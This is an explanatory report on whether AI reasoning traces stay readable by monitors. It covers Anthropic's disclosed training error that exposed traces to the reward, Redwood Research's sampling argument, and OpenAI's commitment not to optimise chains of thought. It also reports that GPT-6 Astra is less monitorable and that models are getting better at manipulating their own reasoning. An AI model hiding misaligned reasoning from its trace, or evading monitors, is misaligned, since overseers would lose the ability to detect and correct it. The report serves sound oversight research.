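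Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally exposed reasoning traces to the reward. According to Redwood Research, a technical error exposed them in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. For Opus 4, the exposure seems to have happened because Anthropic was unsure whether it wanted to avoid such training.

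Redwood Research argues that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of the inputs contained traces, such a sample would miss all of them only about one time in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. It is unclear how much these errors changed the models. One Redwood researcher guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that this is mainly due to indirect pressure. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on the traces being informative.

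OpenAI has made the clearest commitment not to supervise steps. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* refers to an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains the commitment by arguing that training that rewards only outcomes does not directly reward hiding misaligned ideas in the trace. He says OpenAI hid o1-preview's traces from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise them, and secondarily to stop competitors from training on them.

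Even so, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although preserving monitorability is "a core goal" of OpenAI's research. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI denies that direct pressure on the traces caused the decline. If OpenAI is right, avoiding direct reward on the traces was not enough to preserve monitorability.

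Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less than before on reading models' reasoning traces. Models can do more without written reasoning, and they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning process. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so it is becoming harder to leave the reasoning text unsupervised.
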